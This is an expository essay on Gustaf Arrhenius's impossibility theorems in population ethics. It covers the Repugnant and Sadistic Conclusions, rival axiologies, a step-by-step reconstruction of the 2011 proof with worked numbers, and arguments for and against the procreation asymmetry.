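# Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, the procreation asymmetry and human extinction

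## Ranking populations, and the theorem of 2000

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. The British philosopher Derek Parfit shaped the modern field in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), largely by finding cases in which ordinary beliefs about such choices contradict one another. Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, has since turned such contradictions into theorems. In each, he lists a few conditions that any acceptable ranking of populations ought to meet, then proves that no ranking can meet them all.

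### Why different numbers need a theory

Theories of fair distribution mostly take the people concerned as given and ask who should get what. This approach works badly for decisions with very long-term consequences. Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, compares two futures. In one, ten billion people per generation have short, hard lives that are barely worth living. In the other, after a period of adjustment, one billion people per generation live about as well as the most fortunate do today. Most people would pick the smaller population, but it is hard to say what makes it better, because the two futures contain different people.

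McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, sets out an argument of Parfit's that sharpens the difficulty. A couple who conceive at a different time have a different child. Any large social policy shifts the timing of many conceptions, so after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed under another policy. Suppose the policy has left these people with poor lives that are still worth living. They cannot complain that it made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Counting gains and losses to particular people therefore misses what seems wrong with the policy, and one has to compare the populations themselves. A population axiology does this by ranking possible populations as better, worse or equally good.

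The axiologies at issue here rank populations by welfare alone, meaning how well a whole life goes for the person living it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls a life neutral if it has the same welfare as a life with no good or bad components. A life above that level has positive welfare and is worth living, while one below it has negative welfare. Philosophers disagree about what the good and bad components are (pleasures and pains, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship), but the results do not depend on which view is right. The theorem of 2000 does require, though, that welfare be measurable finely enough for averages to make sense.

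Arrhenius's doctoral thesis, *Future Generations* (2000), distinguishes a life's welfare from its contributive value, which is the difference the life makes to the value of the population containing it. Much of the debate in the field is about how the two relate. Totalism ranks populations by total welfare, so a life's contributive value equals its welfare. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by average welfare, so a life has positive contributive value only if its welfare is above the average of everyone else's.

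Many people's first thoughts about having children fit neither view. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argued that a couple have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, but no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. Narveson reasoned that one can break a duty to make people happy only by failing somebody who exists. A childless couple have failed no child of theirs, but a couple who knowingly have a child with a painful lifelong disease have made someone miserable. McMahan named these two claims the Asymmetry and thought they agreed with common sense, but 27 years later still called the Asymmetry extraordinarily difficult to justify. The Asymmetry concerns reasons for acting, whereas totalism and average utilitarianism rank outcomes, so showing that it conflicts with them takes a further step.

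According to totalism, if most future lives would be worth living, extinction would lose an enormous amount of value, nearly all of it in the lives of people not yet born. On the Asymmetry, however, the happiness those people would have had is no reason to prevent extinction, so the case against extinction has to rest on something else, such as the harm to people alive at the time.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

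Parfit's best-known puzzle involves three populations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* labels A, A+ and B. For example, A could have a billion people, all at welfare level 100; A+ a billion at 100 and another billion at 60; and B two billion, all at 85.

A+ seems no worse than A, since it only adds people with lives worth living and the first billion lose nothing. B seems better than A+, since it has more total welfare, more welfare per person, and no inequality. If both judgements are right, A cannot be better than B, because if it were, it would also be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement.

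A fall from 100 to 85 may be acceptable, but the reasoning doesn't limit how large the added group is or how poor its lives are. If the added group is 1,000 billion people at level 1, then a population of 1,001 billion people at level 1.5 has a higher total than the mixed population, a higher average, and perfect equality. It follows that a billion excellent lives are not better than 1,001 billion lives barely worth living.

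The Repugnant Conclusion is the slightly stronger claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Totalism implies it directly, because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total. Borrowing from Parfit, Arrhenius describes these barely worthwhile lives as consisting of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

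Anyone who wants to avoid this has to reject one of the two steps. Rejecting the first means denying the Mere Addition Principle, according to which adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, never makes a population worse. Rejecting the second means accepting that an unequal population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with more welfare. Parfit preferred to reject the first, at least where the added lives are very poor, and told Arrhenius in a referee's report that most people would find this easy to believe.

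### What the rivals to totalism cost

Average utilitarianism blocks the first step, since the 1,000 billion extra people lower the average from 100 to about 1.1. Parfit illustrated a well-known defect of this view by imagining a hell where nearly everyone's life is much worse than nothing. If the inhabitants have children who will suffer slightly less than they do, the average rises, so the view favours adding more tormented people.

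The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise, theory X′. It multiplies average welfare by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of people and k is a constant between 0 and 1. Each further person raises f(n) by less than the one before, and f(n) never reaches 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9. In small populations the theory stays close to totalism. In large ones f(n) hardly moves, so that only the average matters, and this is how Ng escapes the Repugnant Conclusion.

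Arrhenius's counterexample sets k = 0.9 and starts with a single person at level 100, whose population has the value 100. Adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34 and f(3) = 2.71, for a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and f(2) = 1.9, for a value of about 94. By this measure, it is better to add one person whose life is worse than neutral than two people whose lives are worth living. This is an instance of what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

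The theory also gives the wrong result for populations of miserable people. A population of one person at −100 has a value of −100. Adding a second person at −1 raises the value to about −96, even though the only change is one more bad life.

Ng accepted that theory X′ violates the Mere Addition Principle and suggested keeping k close to 1, so that the violations would arise only in less troubling cases. But the theory behaves like average utilitarianism in a large enough population whatever k is, and the sadistic cases return. A k close to 1 also brings the theory nearer to totalism and leads to results much like the Repugnant Conclusion. *Revisiting variable value population principles* proves, for a general class of variable value theories and under a fairly mild assumption about their behaviour in the limit, that theories which avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

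Theodore Sider tried discounting individual lives instead of the whole population. Among people with positive welfare, his principle counts the best-off person's welfare in full, multiplies the second best-off person's by a fraction k, the third's by k², and so on. It discounts people with negative welfare separately, starting from the worst off. The principle respects the Mere Addition Principle and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is strongly biased towards the better off. With k = 0.5, two people at 10 have a combined value of 15, while one person at 13 and another at 5 have a value of 15.5. The second pair ranks higher despite having less total welfare and less equality. Because of this bias, Sider did not endorse the principle.

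Krister Bykvist found a stranger case, in which Sider's principle implies that creating a hellish life along with a life barely worth living would improve the world. If the world already contains many hellish lives, another one counts for almost nothing, while the first life barely worth living counts in full.

Critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend, is the simplest of the rivals. It subtracts a positive constant, the critical level, from each person's welfare and sums the results. Adding lives that are worth living but fall below the critical level therefore makes a population worse, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. However, the theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 10, twenty new people at +5 contribute −100 and five new people at −5 contribute −75, so it is better to add the five people whose lives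 are not worth living.

Arrhenius shows that the theory also has a stronger implication. For any population of people who all have negative welfare, however large and badly off, some population of people who all have positive welfare is worse. A million people at −100 have a value of −110 million, while 120 million people at +9 have a value of −120 million. Even a change that raises total welfare, average welfare and everybody's individual welfare can make the outcome worse by this measure. Ten people at 5 have a value of −50, but a hundred people at 9 have a value of −100. This last result seems to me hard to reconcile with the theory's aim of protecting quality of life against sheer numbers.

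### The theorem

Sider's principle violates equality, and the other rivals violate the Mere Addition Principle. Many philosophers were willing to drop the Mere Addition Principle anyway, and in 2000 Arrhenius asked whether dropping it is enough. His theorem replaces it with three weaker conditions.

Under the Dominance Principle, one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second. Under the Addition Principle, if adding people who are worse off than those already there makes things worse, then adding a greater number of people, all at still lower levels, is at least as bad. Under the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle, there is some number n for which adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

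Arrhenius proves that any axiology satisfying all three implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower total and average welfare.

The third condition is meant to exclude maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member. Maximin satisfies the other two conditions and avoids all three conclusions by letting one slightly bad life outweigh any number of superb ones. It therefore ranks a world of billions of flourishing people and one person just below neutral as worse than a world where every life is barely worth living.

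Some philosophers would accept one of the conclusions. Torbjörn Tännsjö defends the Repugnant Conclusion, and Erik Carlson has questioned whether the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable. Arrhenius finds the arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion unsatisfactory, but the theorem does not show which belief we should give up.

It also assumes that the ranking is complete, meaning that of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. One can reasonably question this. Suppose no population of lives barely worth living is better than some excellent population A. Given completeness, it follows that A is at least as good as all of them. Someone who thinks that some populations are incomparable can accept the premise and reject the inference. Arrhenius replies that if only welfare matters, and different people's welfare can be compared, it is unclear why an excellent population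 and one of lives barely worth living should be incomparable. Other values, such as liberty, might supply a reason, but one can compare only populations that are equal in those respects. Later theorems don't need the assumption. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, requires a ranking to be transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) but allows incomparable populations.

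### The later papers and the unpublished book

The thesis contains six theorems. The first four are about the goodness of populations. The fifth and sixth extend the problem to theories of what one ought to do, so a philosopher cannot avoid it simply by refusing to rank outcomes. In *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* (2003), Arrhenius replaced the condition of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion with that of avoiding a worse one, where the population ranked as better contains terrible lives as well as drab ones. That proof still used a relative of the Mere Addition Principle, which Arrhenius regarded as controversial. Arrhenius (2009) replaced it with weaker conditions, and the 2011 chapter presents a theorem with the same five conditions.

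Arrhenius brings this work together in a book manuscript, *Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations* (2009). In October 2013, Academia Europaea's *Gustaf Arrhenius* listed it as forthcoming from Oxford University Press in 2014, and Arrhenius published a summary of it in 2017, but no published edition appears to exist. *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, which Arrhenius co-edited, is a different book.

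The thesis and the manuscript number the theorems differently. The sixth theorem in the thesis concerns what one ought to do. The manuscript's "Sixth Impossibility Theorem", which more recent papers tend to cite, concerns goodness and has the conditions of the 2011 chapter.

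## The theorem of 2011, step by step

The theorem of 2000 leaves room for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, as several philosophers do, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Jesper Ryberg and Tännsjö. Arrhenius therefore looked for a condition that even they would find hard to reject. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, some population consisting of those terrible lives and lives barely worth living is better. A million people with superb lives would then be a worse outcome than a billion people in lifelong agony together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

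One can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Totalism implies both.

### The five conditions

Arrhenius numbers the possible welfare levels in order. Level 0 is neutral, and lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. Neighbouring levels differ only slightly. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (Thomas 2016) compares the difference to the welfare a person gets from one gram of chocolate.

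Egalitarian Dominance is the Dominance Principle from 2000, restricted to cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal. It implies, for example, that a population of a thousand people at welfare level 60 is better than one of a thousand people at various levels between 20 and 50.

General Non-Extreme Priority concerns a slight loss to one person, however badly off. Suppose someone in lifelong pain has to bear it for a minute longer, and in return n other people have excellent lives instead of drab ones. According to the condition, this outcome is no worse if n is large enough, and the same n is enough regardless of who else exists. Simon Knutsson rejects trades in which some people's happiness grows at the expense of someone who suffers, so he does not regard the theorems as a problem for views that rule out such trades.

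Non-Elitism also allows a slight loss to one person, but here the people who gain start out worse off than the person who loses. Imagine one person at level 50 and a crowd at level 10. If the crowd is large enough, an outcome with the one person and the whole crowd at 49 is no worse. The condition applies only when everyone else is between 10 and 50.

Weak Non-Sadism is much easier to accept than a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. It requires only that there is some addition of miserable lives, as large and as terrible as one likes, that is no better than adding any number of people whose lives are worth living. That addition might be a million people in agony from birth to death. Critical-level utilitarianism and average utilitarianism both violate even this condition. For example, average utilitarianism ranks adding a million people at level −100 to a billion people at level 100 above adding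 1,000 billion at level 1, because the first lowers the average only to 99.8 and the second lowers it to about 1.1.

Weak Quality Addition replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion. It requires that, for any existing population, there be some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of drab lives. A defender of the condition may choose very large numbers of both excellent and terrible lives. The condition is slightly stronger than a denial of the Very Repugnant Conclusion because it must hold whatever population already exists.

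### The loop

According to the theorem, no population axiology satisfies all five conditions. The proof goes through five populations and returns to the first. In this illustration, excellent lives are at level 50 and miserable ones at −50. Group A has 10 people, H has 100, E has 5, B has 105 and C has 10,005. The last column uses a critical level of 10.

| Population | Total welfare | Average | Critical-level value |
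|---|---|---|---|
| A and H (110 excellent lives), E (5 miserable lives) | 5,250 | 45.7 | 4,100 |
| A (10 excellent lives), B (105 lives at level 3) | 815 | 7.1 | −335 |
| B and C (10,110 lives at level 3) | 30,330 | 3 | −70,770 |
| 10,110 lives at level 2 | 20,220 | 2 | −80,880 |
| A and H (110 excellent lives), 10,000 lives at level 1 | 15,500 | 1.5 | −85,600 |

1. A, H and E together are at least as good as A and B. Moving from the second population to the first, five people fall from level 3 to −50 and a hundred rise from 3 to 50. General Non-Extreme Priority permits one slight loss at a time, so the proof applies it repeatedly, with a fresh batch of people rising to excellent lives each time, until all five have fallen the whole way.
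2. A and B are at least as good as B and C. This is the quality comparison: given that B exists, adding ten excellent lives is at least as good as adding 10,005 drab ones.
3. B and C are better than 10,110 people at level 2, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. The 10,110 people at level 2 are at least as good as A and H with 10,000 people at level 1. Here the proof applies Non-Elitism repeatedly. The 110 people with excellent lives come down one level at a time, and at each level enough people rise from level 1 to join them.
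5. A and H with 10,000 people at level 1 are at least as good as A, H and E, by Weak Non-Sadism.

Since the third comparison is strict, the first population would have to be better than itself.

The group sizes are only illustrative. In the proof, the conditions determine them. Weak Non-Sadism determines E, and General Non-Extreme Priority then determines how large H must be to compensate for E. The quality condition determines A, and Non-Elitism determines the number of people at level 1. In Arrhenius's construction for step 4, enough people join the descending group at each level to at least double it. Bringing 110 people down 48 levels, from 50 to 2, would produce a group of more than 30 quadrillion.

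Totalists accept every comparison except the second, where they rank the 10,110 drab lives far above the mixed population. They therefore have to give up Weak Quality Addition and accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Average and critical-level utilitarians accept the first four comparisons and reject the fifth, so they have to give up Weak Non-Sadism.

Joining the comparisons into a loop requires transitivity but not a complete ranking, because the conditions supply every comparison in the chain. The theorem also requires less precise measurement of welfare than its predecessor, which needed averages. Arrhenius compares it with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking. The standard remedy for Arrow's result is to allow comparisons of welfare between people, but that fails here because the contradiction remains even with complete information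 about each person's welfare.

### A repair to the proof

The second comparison is between excellent lives and drab ones, whereas in Weak Quality Addition the side with drab lives also includes terrible ones. Arrhenius connects the two with a lemma, but Thomas found a mistake in the proof.

The lemma starts from an arbitrary background population X. Weak Quality Addition guarantees that there are some terrible lives and a number of excellent lives such that adding the excellent lives to X is at least as good as adding the terrible lives and any number of drab ones. General Non-Extreme Priority then gives a further group of excellent lives, A1, large enough to compensate for making drab lives terrible. Arrhenius next applies the first comparison to X and A1 together, but Weak Quality Addition guaranteed it only for X alone. Starting again with X and A1 as the background doesn't help, because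 Weak Quality Addition might then give different terrible lives, which would require a different A1.

Choosing the terrible lives first repairs the proof. Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, states the condition that the proof needs, which is that the same terrible lives must work for every background population, though the number of excellent lives may vary. A1 is then fixed before the quality comparison is made, and the proof works. Thornley still finds this slightly stronger condition compelling.

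Thomas gives the result in the opposite direction. The other four conditions imply that, for any number of terrible lives, there is some background population to which adding them and enough drab lives is better than adding any given number of excellent ones. Thomas considers this not much less repugnant than what Arrhenius set out to prove, and I think that is right. Someone who thinks adding enough excellent lives is always at least as good as adding any number of drab ones can assert the second comparison directly, without the lemma. The fourth theorem in Arrhenius's thesis does this, and the mistake does not affect it.

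### Can slight losses add up to a large one?

A more serious objection concerns the proof's repeated use of slight losses. The proof assumes Finite Fine-Grainedness, which says that a finite chain of slight differences links any two welfare levels. Carlson (2015) argues in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that Arrhenius has not justified this assumption.

Arrhenius considers two possibilities. Either there are finitely many welfare levels between any two, or there is always a further level between them, in which case the proof can use a finely spaced selection of levels. Carlson describes a third, in which each welfare level is represented by a pair of whole numbers (h, l), and the pairs are ranked by h first, with l used only to break ties. Every level then has a next level up; for example, (1, 2) comes right after (1, 1). But infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1)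 and (2, 1), so no finite number of one-unit increases in l leads from one to the other.

Here h stands for superior goods and l for inferior ones. Parfit held that a century of ecstasy would be better for a person than an endless drab life, even if each day of the drab life added the same amount of value. Thornley cites a similar case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a soul chooses between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and an oyster's life of mild pleasure, which can be made as long as one likes. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted.

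Lexical totalism extends this to populations by adding up superior and inferior goods separately and comparing the totals of superior goods first. Carlson shows that it satisfies all five conditions, provided a slight difference never involves superior goods. Drab lives, which contain no net superior goods, can't make up for terrible ones, so the view also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

Under lexical totalism, the loop breaks at step 4. If each excellent life has the value (1, 0), each miserable life (−1, 0) and each drab life (0, 1), (0, 2) or (0, 3), the 10,110 people at level 2 have a total of (0, 20,220), and the population with 110 excellent lives has a total of (110, 10,000). Lexical totalism therefore ranks the second population higher. This is consistent with Non-Elitism, because no number of slight losses takes away anyone's superior goods. The other four comparisons hold.

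Philosophers disagree about whether welfare has this structure. Autonomy, love and meaning seem to be able to come in small amounts, and two lives that differ slightly in how much love they contain presumably differ only slightly in welfare. Carlson suggests that an excellent life may instead need several kinds of goods in combination. Extra pleasure can always improve an impoverished life a little without ever making it excellent. To become excellent, the life must at some point gain a new kind of good, such as knowledge or friendship. Carlson thinks that gaining one can't be an arbitrarily slight improvement, but the improvement from a first, faint friendship might well be that slight.

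Calvin Baker raises a different objection to lexical views. He imagines a finite series of lives containing nothing but pain, from a long life of agony to a single second of barely noticeable discomfort. Each life is half a second shorter than the one before, or its pain is slightly less intense. If enough lives of agony are worse than any number of the mildest lives, then, given some plausible assumptions about adding up value, the series contains two adjacent lives such that no number of the milder is worse than one of the harsher. Ten billion people living the milder life would then be no worse than one person living the harsher, though the two lives barely differ.

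A defender could treat only happiness lexically and let suffering add up in the ordinary way. On that view, some fixed number of excellent lives outweighs any number of drab ones. However many mildly bad lives there are, enough drab lives outweigh them, and however many terrible lives there are, some larger number of mildly bad lives is worse. So that fixed number of excellent lives outweighs any number of terrible lives, which seems worse than what the lexical view was meant to avoid. Baker notes that one can block the argument by denying that drab lives ever outweigh mildly bad ones, but that denial is odd if each drab life makes the world better.

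### Risky choices

Thornley has a reply that works even if some differences in welfare are too large to divide into slight ones. Nobody who makes a choice affecting population knows exactly who will exist as a result, so in practice we need to rank prospects, which assign probabilities to different populations. A loss that is not slight can still have a very small probability.

Thornley therefore replaces Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority with risky versions. Suppose that one person has a life with autonomy and many others have only simple pleasures. Risky Non-Elitism requires that some tiny increase in that person's risk of losing autonomy is acceptable if enough of the others get a little more pleasure. The increase can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads, flipped a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, would have had a chance below 10⁻⁷³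 of landing heads even once.

If each increase in risk is 1/k, applying the condition k times, with a new group of beneficiaries each time, makes the loss certain. By transitivity, this certain loss is also acceptable if enough people benefit. The original conditions then hold across the gap between superior and inferior goods, and the contradiction returns. Defenders of lexical views must therefore give up transitivity or reject at least one of the two risky conditions. Lexical totalists who rank prospects by expected value can keep the risky version of General Non-Extreme Priority but have to reject Risky Non-Elitism. They would refuse the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ increase in risk no matter how many people stood to gain a little more pleasure.

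The condition must hold whatever the person's existing risk is. Someone who accepts the first increase but refuses a later one would need to explain why the same tiny increase becomes unacceptable when the risk is already, say, 40 per cent. I find the reply strong, although it shows only that lexical views have a serious drawback, which some people may be willing to accept.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, consider a different hope, that the theorems might not matter in practice because they cover only outcomes that are certain. Their main additional condition is that one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world. If several policies all lead to the same population when a coin lands heads, but to different populations when it lands tails, the policies must be ranked in the same order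 as the populations that follow tails. Any contradiction in the ranking of populations therefore reappears in the ranking of policies. In the published version, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) prove that every impossibility theorem about outcomes that are certain carries over to prospects in this way. But the conditions carried over still rely on Finite Fine-Grainedness, so Thornley's separate reply to lexical views is still needed.

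Risk also creates problems for the individual theories. Someone who ranks prospects by expected average welfare would give up a guaranteed population at level 100 for a 99.9 per cent chance of a population at level 1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of one at level 200,000. Totalism has a similar problem. A million people at level 100 have a total welfare of 100 million. A 99.9 per cent chance of a million people at −100, with a 0.1 per cent chance of 200 billion people at level 1, has an expected total of 100.1 million and so ranks higher. Arrhenius and Stefánsson acknowledge that the problem comes partly from expected utility theory, which allows a good enough outcome to outweigh almost any odds against it. An upper limit on individual welfare would protect average utilitarianism, but totalism would also need a limit on the number of people.

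## Arrhenius's case against the Asymmetry, and the replies

None of the theorem's five conditions mentions the Asymmetry. Arrhenius argues against it separately, in a section of the thesis just over a page long. Because the theorems rank populations, he first restates the Asymmetry as a claim about goodness. According to this Asymmetry Principle, other things being equal, adding a life with positive welfare makes a population neither better nor worse, while adding a life with negative welfare makes it worse.

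The philosopher Jan Österberg accepts both halves of the Asymmetry. He finds it obvious that a world with one unhappy person is worse than a world with no sentient beings, but cannot see that a world with one happy person is better. Arrhenius suspects that people who share this reaction are thinking of crowding, or of resources that could have gone to those already suffering. The phrase "other things being equal" rules out both, and Arrhenius sees nothing odd in saying that, under that condition, an extra, very happy person improves the world.

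Arrhenius's main argument doesn't depend on that reaction. He compares creating a thousand people whose lives are barely worth living with creating a thousand others whose lives are excellent. The Asymmetry Principle implies that neither addition makes things better or worse. He infers that the two resulting populations are equally good or incomparable. But Egalitarian Dominance ranks the population with excellent lives higher, so he concludes that every theory containing the Asymmetry Principle violates Dominance and that we have to give the principle up.

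### Happy lives that count for nothing

Whether this follows depends on what "neither better nor worse" means. If it means "exactly as good", the simplest such rule adds up negative welfare and ignores positive welfare. This rule gives both groups of a thousand a value of zero, so it violates Dominance, as Arrhenius claims.

The rule also violates General Non-Extreme Priority. One person at −10 and any number of people at +100 have a combined value of −10, while one person at −9 and the same number at +1 have a value of −9. The second, drab population ranks higher, even if billions of people lose nearly everything good in their lives so that one person can gain slightly. The rule meets the other three conditions. Happy additions never lower a population's value, so the rule cannot rank miserable additions above happy ones, and drab lives never make up for terrible ones.

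A defender can't avoid this problem by treating only some happy lives as exactly neutral. If a world with one person at 50 were exactly as good as an empty world, then by Dominance a world with one person at 60 would be better than an empty world, which contradicts the Asymmetry Principle. To keep both principles, a defender has to say that a happy life is never exactly neutral.

### Happy lives that are incomparable with no lives

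The alternative is to say that adding a happy person produces a population incomparable with the original. Arrhenius's inference then fails, because two things that are each incomparable with a third can still differ in value. Arrhenius quotes an example from Parfit in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. Being a writer might be no better than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer, yet being the more successful writer is better than being the less successful one.

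The thesis describes a rule that works like this three chapters before the argument against the Asymmetry. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed replacing the single critical level with a range. With a range from 0 to 100, one subtracts a number c from each person's welfare and sums the results. One population is better than another only if its total is higher for every c from 0 to 100.

Adding a person at 50 raises the total if c is 20 and lowers it if c is 80, so the populations with and without that person are incomparable. Adding a person at −50 lowers the total for every c. The rule therefore satisfies the Asymmetry Principle for lives below 100, and a defender who wants it to cover better lives can raise the upper limit. It also satisfies Dominance. For example, a thousand people at 90 beat a thousand people at 1 by 89,000 whatever c is, because c is subtracted a thousand times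 from each total. For the same reason, the rule ranks any two populations of equal size as totalism does, and so satisfies General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism.

The problem appears when the groups being added differ in size. Compare adding ten people at +10 with adding one person at −100. If c is 0, the ten happy people contribute 100 and the miserable person −100. If c is 100, they contribute −900 and −200. So the rule does not rank ten lives worth living above one life of torment. A larger group of miserable people does not help, since adding a million people at −100 is still incomparable to adding about 2.3 million at +10. The rule therefore violates Weak Non-Sadism, which requires the happy addition to be at least as good. It also fails Weak Quality Addition, because at c = 0 any number of excellent lives can be outweighed by enough drab ones.

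The argument from Dominance is therefore invalid as it stands, but this way of avoiding its conclusion has implausible implications. Arrhenius finds it "hardly intuitive" that excellent populations are incomparable with huge drab ones, and even less intuitive that hellish lives are incomparable with good ones. Some lives may differ so much in kind that neither is better, but it would be bizarre to say that of a life in hell and a life worth living.

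### How far incomparability spreads

Parfit also came to rely on incomparability, which he called imprecision. He first proposed that worlds are less precisely comparable when they contain different numbers of people. After an exchange with Arrhenius, he instead traced the imprecision to a conflict between values, such as the quality of the best things in life and the total quantity of welfare. A larger population with slightly worse lives would then be only imprecisely as good as a smaller one. Since that relation is not transitive, a long series of such steps need not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

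Arrhenius objects that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living. Someone might have sixty splendid years and then twenty years of horrible suffering. A population of such lives need not lack any of the best things, so there is no conflict of values to make the comparison with a smaller, excellent population imprecise. If Parfit accepts that enough of these lives would be better than the smaller population, he must accept the same of drab lives of potatoes and Muzak. A population of equally many drab lives, each slightly better overall than the sixty-and-twenty lives, would be better still by Egalitarian Dominance, a condition Arrhenius calls as uncontroversial as any in population ethics.

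Incomparability can also be "greedy", John Broome's word for incomparability that spreads well beyond the cases where it seemed plausible. Suppose one person falls from 60 to 50, which is plainly a change for the worse. Now suppose the change also creates a new person at 50. On the critical-range rule, the difference is 40 − c, which runs from +40 to −60, so the outcome is no longer worse. The new person's happiness was supposed to be no reason for anything, yet it cancels the objection to harming somebody else. This seems a more serious problem for a defender of the Asymmetry than the failure of Weak Non-Sadism, because it conflicts with the thought behind the Asymmetry.

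### Better for whom?

Many people hold the Asymmetry because they think one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Arrhenius calls this the Person Affecting Restriction. The Asymmetry follows from it if we also assume that a life worth living is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, but a life of misery is worse.

These premises rule out the appeal to incomparability. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, describes two futures that are equally good for everyone now alive. In one, later people have lives barely worth living, and in the other, different people have excellent lives. The excellent future is not better for present people, for the people who would live only in the other future, or for the people who would live in it, since existing is no better for them than not existing.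 The restriction therefore implies that the excellent future cannot be better at all, which contradicts Dominance if one compares only the two groups of future people.

The added premise is also hard to defend. Broome argued that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because never existing would then have been worse for that person, and there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Arrhenius points out that, by the same reasoning, existing in misery cannot be worse for a person than never existing. Anyone who uses Broome's argument to deny that we have a reason to create happy people therefore cannot say that we should not create miserable people because existing is worse for them than never existing.

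The thesis contains a more practical example, the Energy Policy Case. A country can adopt an energy policy that slightly benefits its present inhabitants, but the waste will ruin the lives of people in the future. Without the policy, other people will exist in their place and have very good lives. Arrhenius uses the case against several views that give special status to certain people:

- Presentists count only people who exist now.
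- Necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever we choose.
- Comparativists, when comparing two outcomes, count only people who exist in both.

All three have to favour the policy, because the only people they count gain from it. Adding the Asymmetry helps in this case, because the future people's misery then counts against the policy. But one can change the example so that the waste leaves them with lives barely worth living. Then neither their happiness nor that of the people who could have replaced them counts, and a marginal benefit to present people is again enough to favour the policy.

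Comparativism can also rank outcomes in a cycle. Suppose Ann has welfare 20 and Bo has 10 in the first outcome, Bo has 20 and Cy has 10 in the second, and Cy has 20 and Ann has 10 in the third. Only Bo exists in both of the first two outcomes, and Bo is better off in the second, so comparativism ranks the second above the first. By the same reasoning, it ranks the third above the second because Cy is better off, and the first above the third because Ann is better off.

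One could weaken these views by giving other people's welfare less weight instead of none. The economist Partha Dasgupta suggested counting the living standards of existing people twice. But when a choice does not affect existing people, this is the same as totalism and still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Österberg's own theory, Pessimism Utilitarianism, counts all unhappiness, and all the happiness of people who will exist whatever one does. Among happy people whose existence depends on the choice, it counts only the least happy, up to the smallest number of such people in any option. If one option is to create nobody, that number is zero, so creating a group with barely good lives is exactly as good as creating the same group with excellent lives. Dominance therefore fails, though it would hold if creating nobody were not an option.

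A second result is odder for a theory meant to give priority to suffering. Suppose a million people will exist in any case, all at 100. Raising each of them to 101 adds a million units, which outweighs the creation of 9,000 new people at −100. So tiny gains to people who are already well off can outweigh new lives of torment, even though the happiness of new people counts for nothing under the theory.

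### Putting suffering first

Some philosophers deny that some people's extra happiness can make up for someone else's misery. One of them, Knutsson (2024), examines six of Arrhenius's theorems and finds that four require this to be possible. The other two compare larger and smaller amounts of positive welfare, which Knutsson thinks does not exist. Arrhenius wrote in 2017 that everyone seems to agree on the conditions, but Knutsson does not, and neither do writers cited in the 2024 paper, such as Christoph Fehige and Clark Wolf.

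This route does not require denying that positive welfare exists. Wolf's theory ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles to settle ties. Suppose that when two outcomes contain equal misery, the one with more happiness is better if their populations are the same size, and the two are incomparable if the sizes differ. This rule obeys the Asymmetry Principle. It satisfies Dominance, because a thousand excellent lives rank above a thousand drab ones on the tie-break. It also satisfies Non-Elitism, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition, and violates only General Non-Extreme Priority. So the Asymmetry Principle is compatible with four of the five conditions, including the one Arrhenius used against it.

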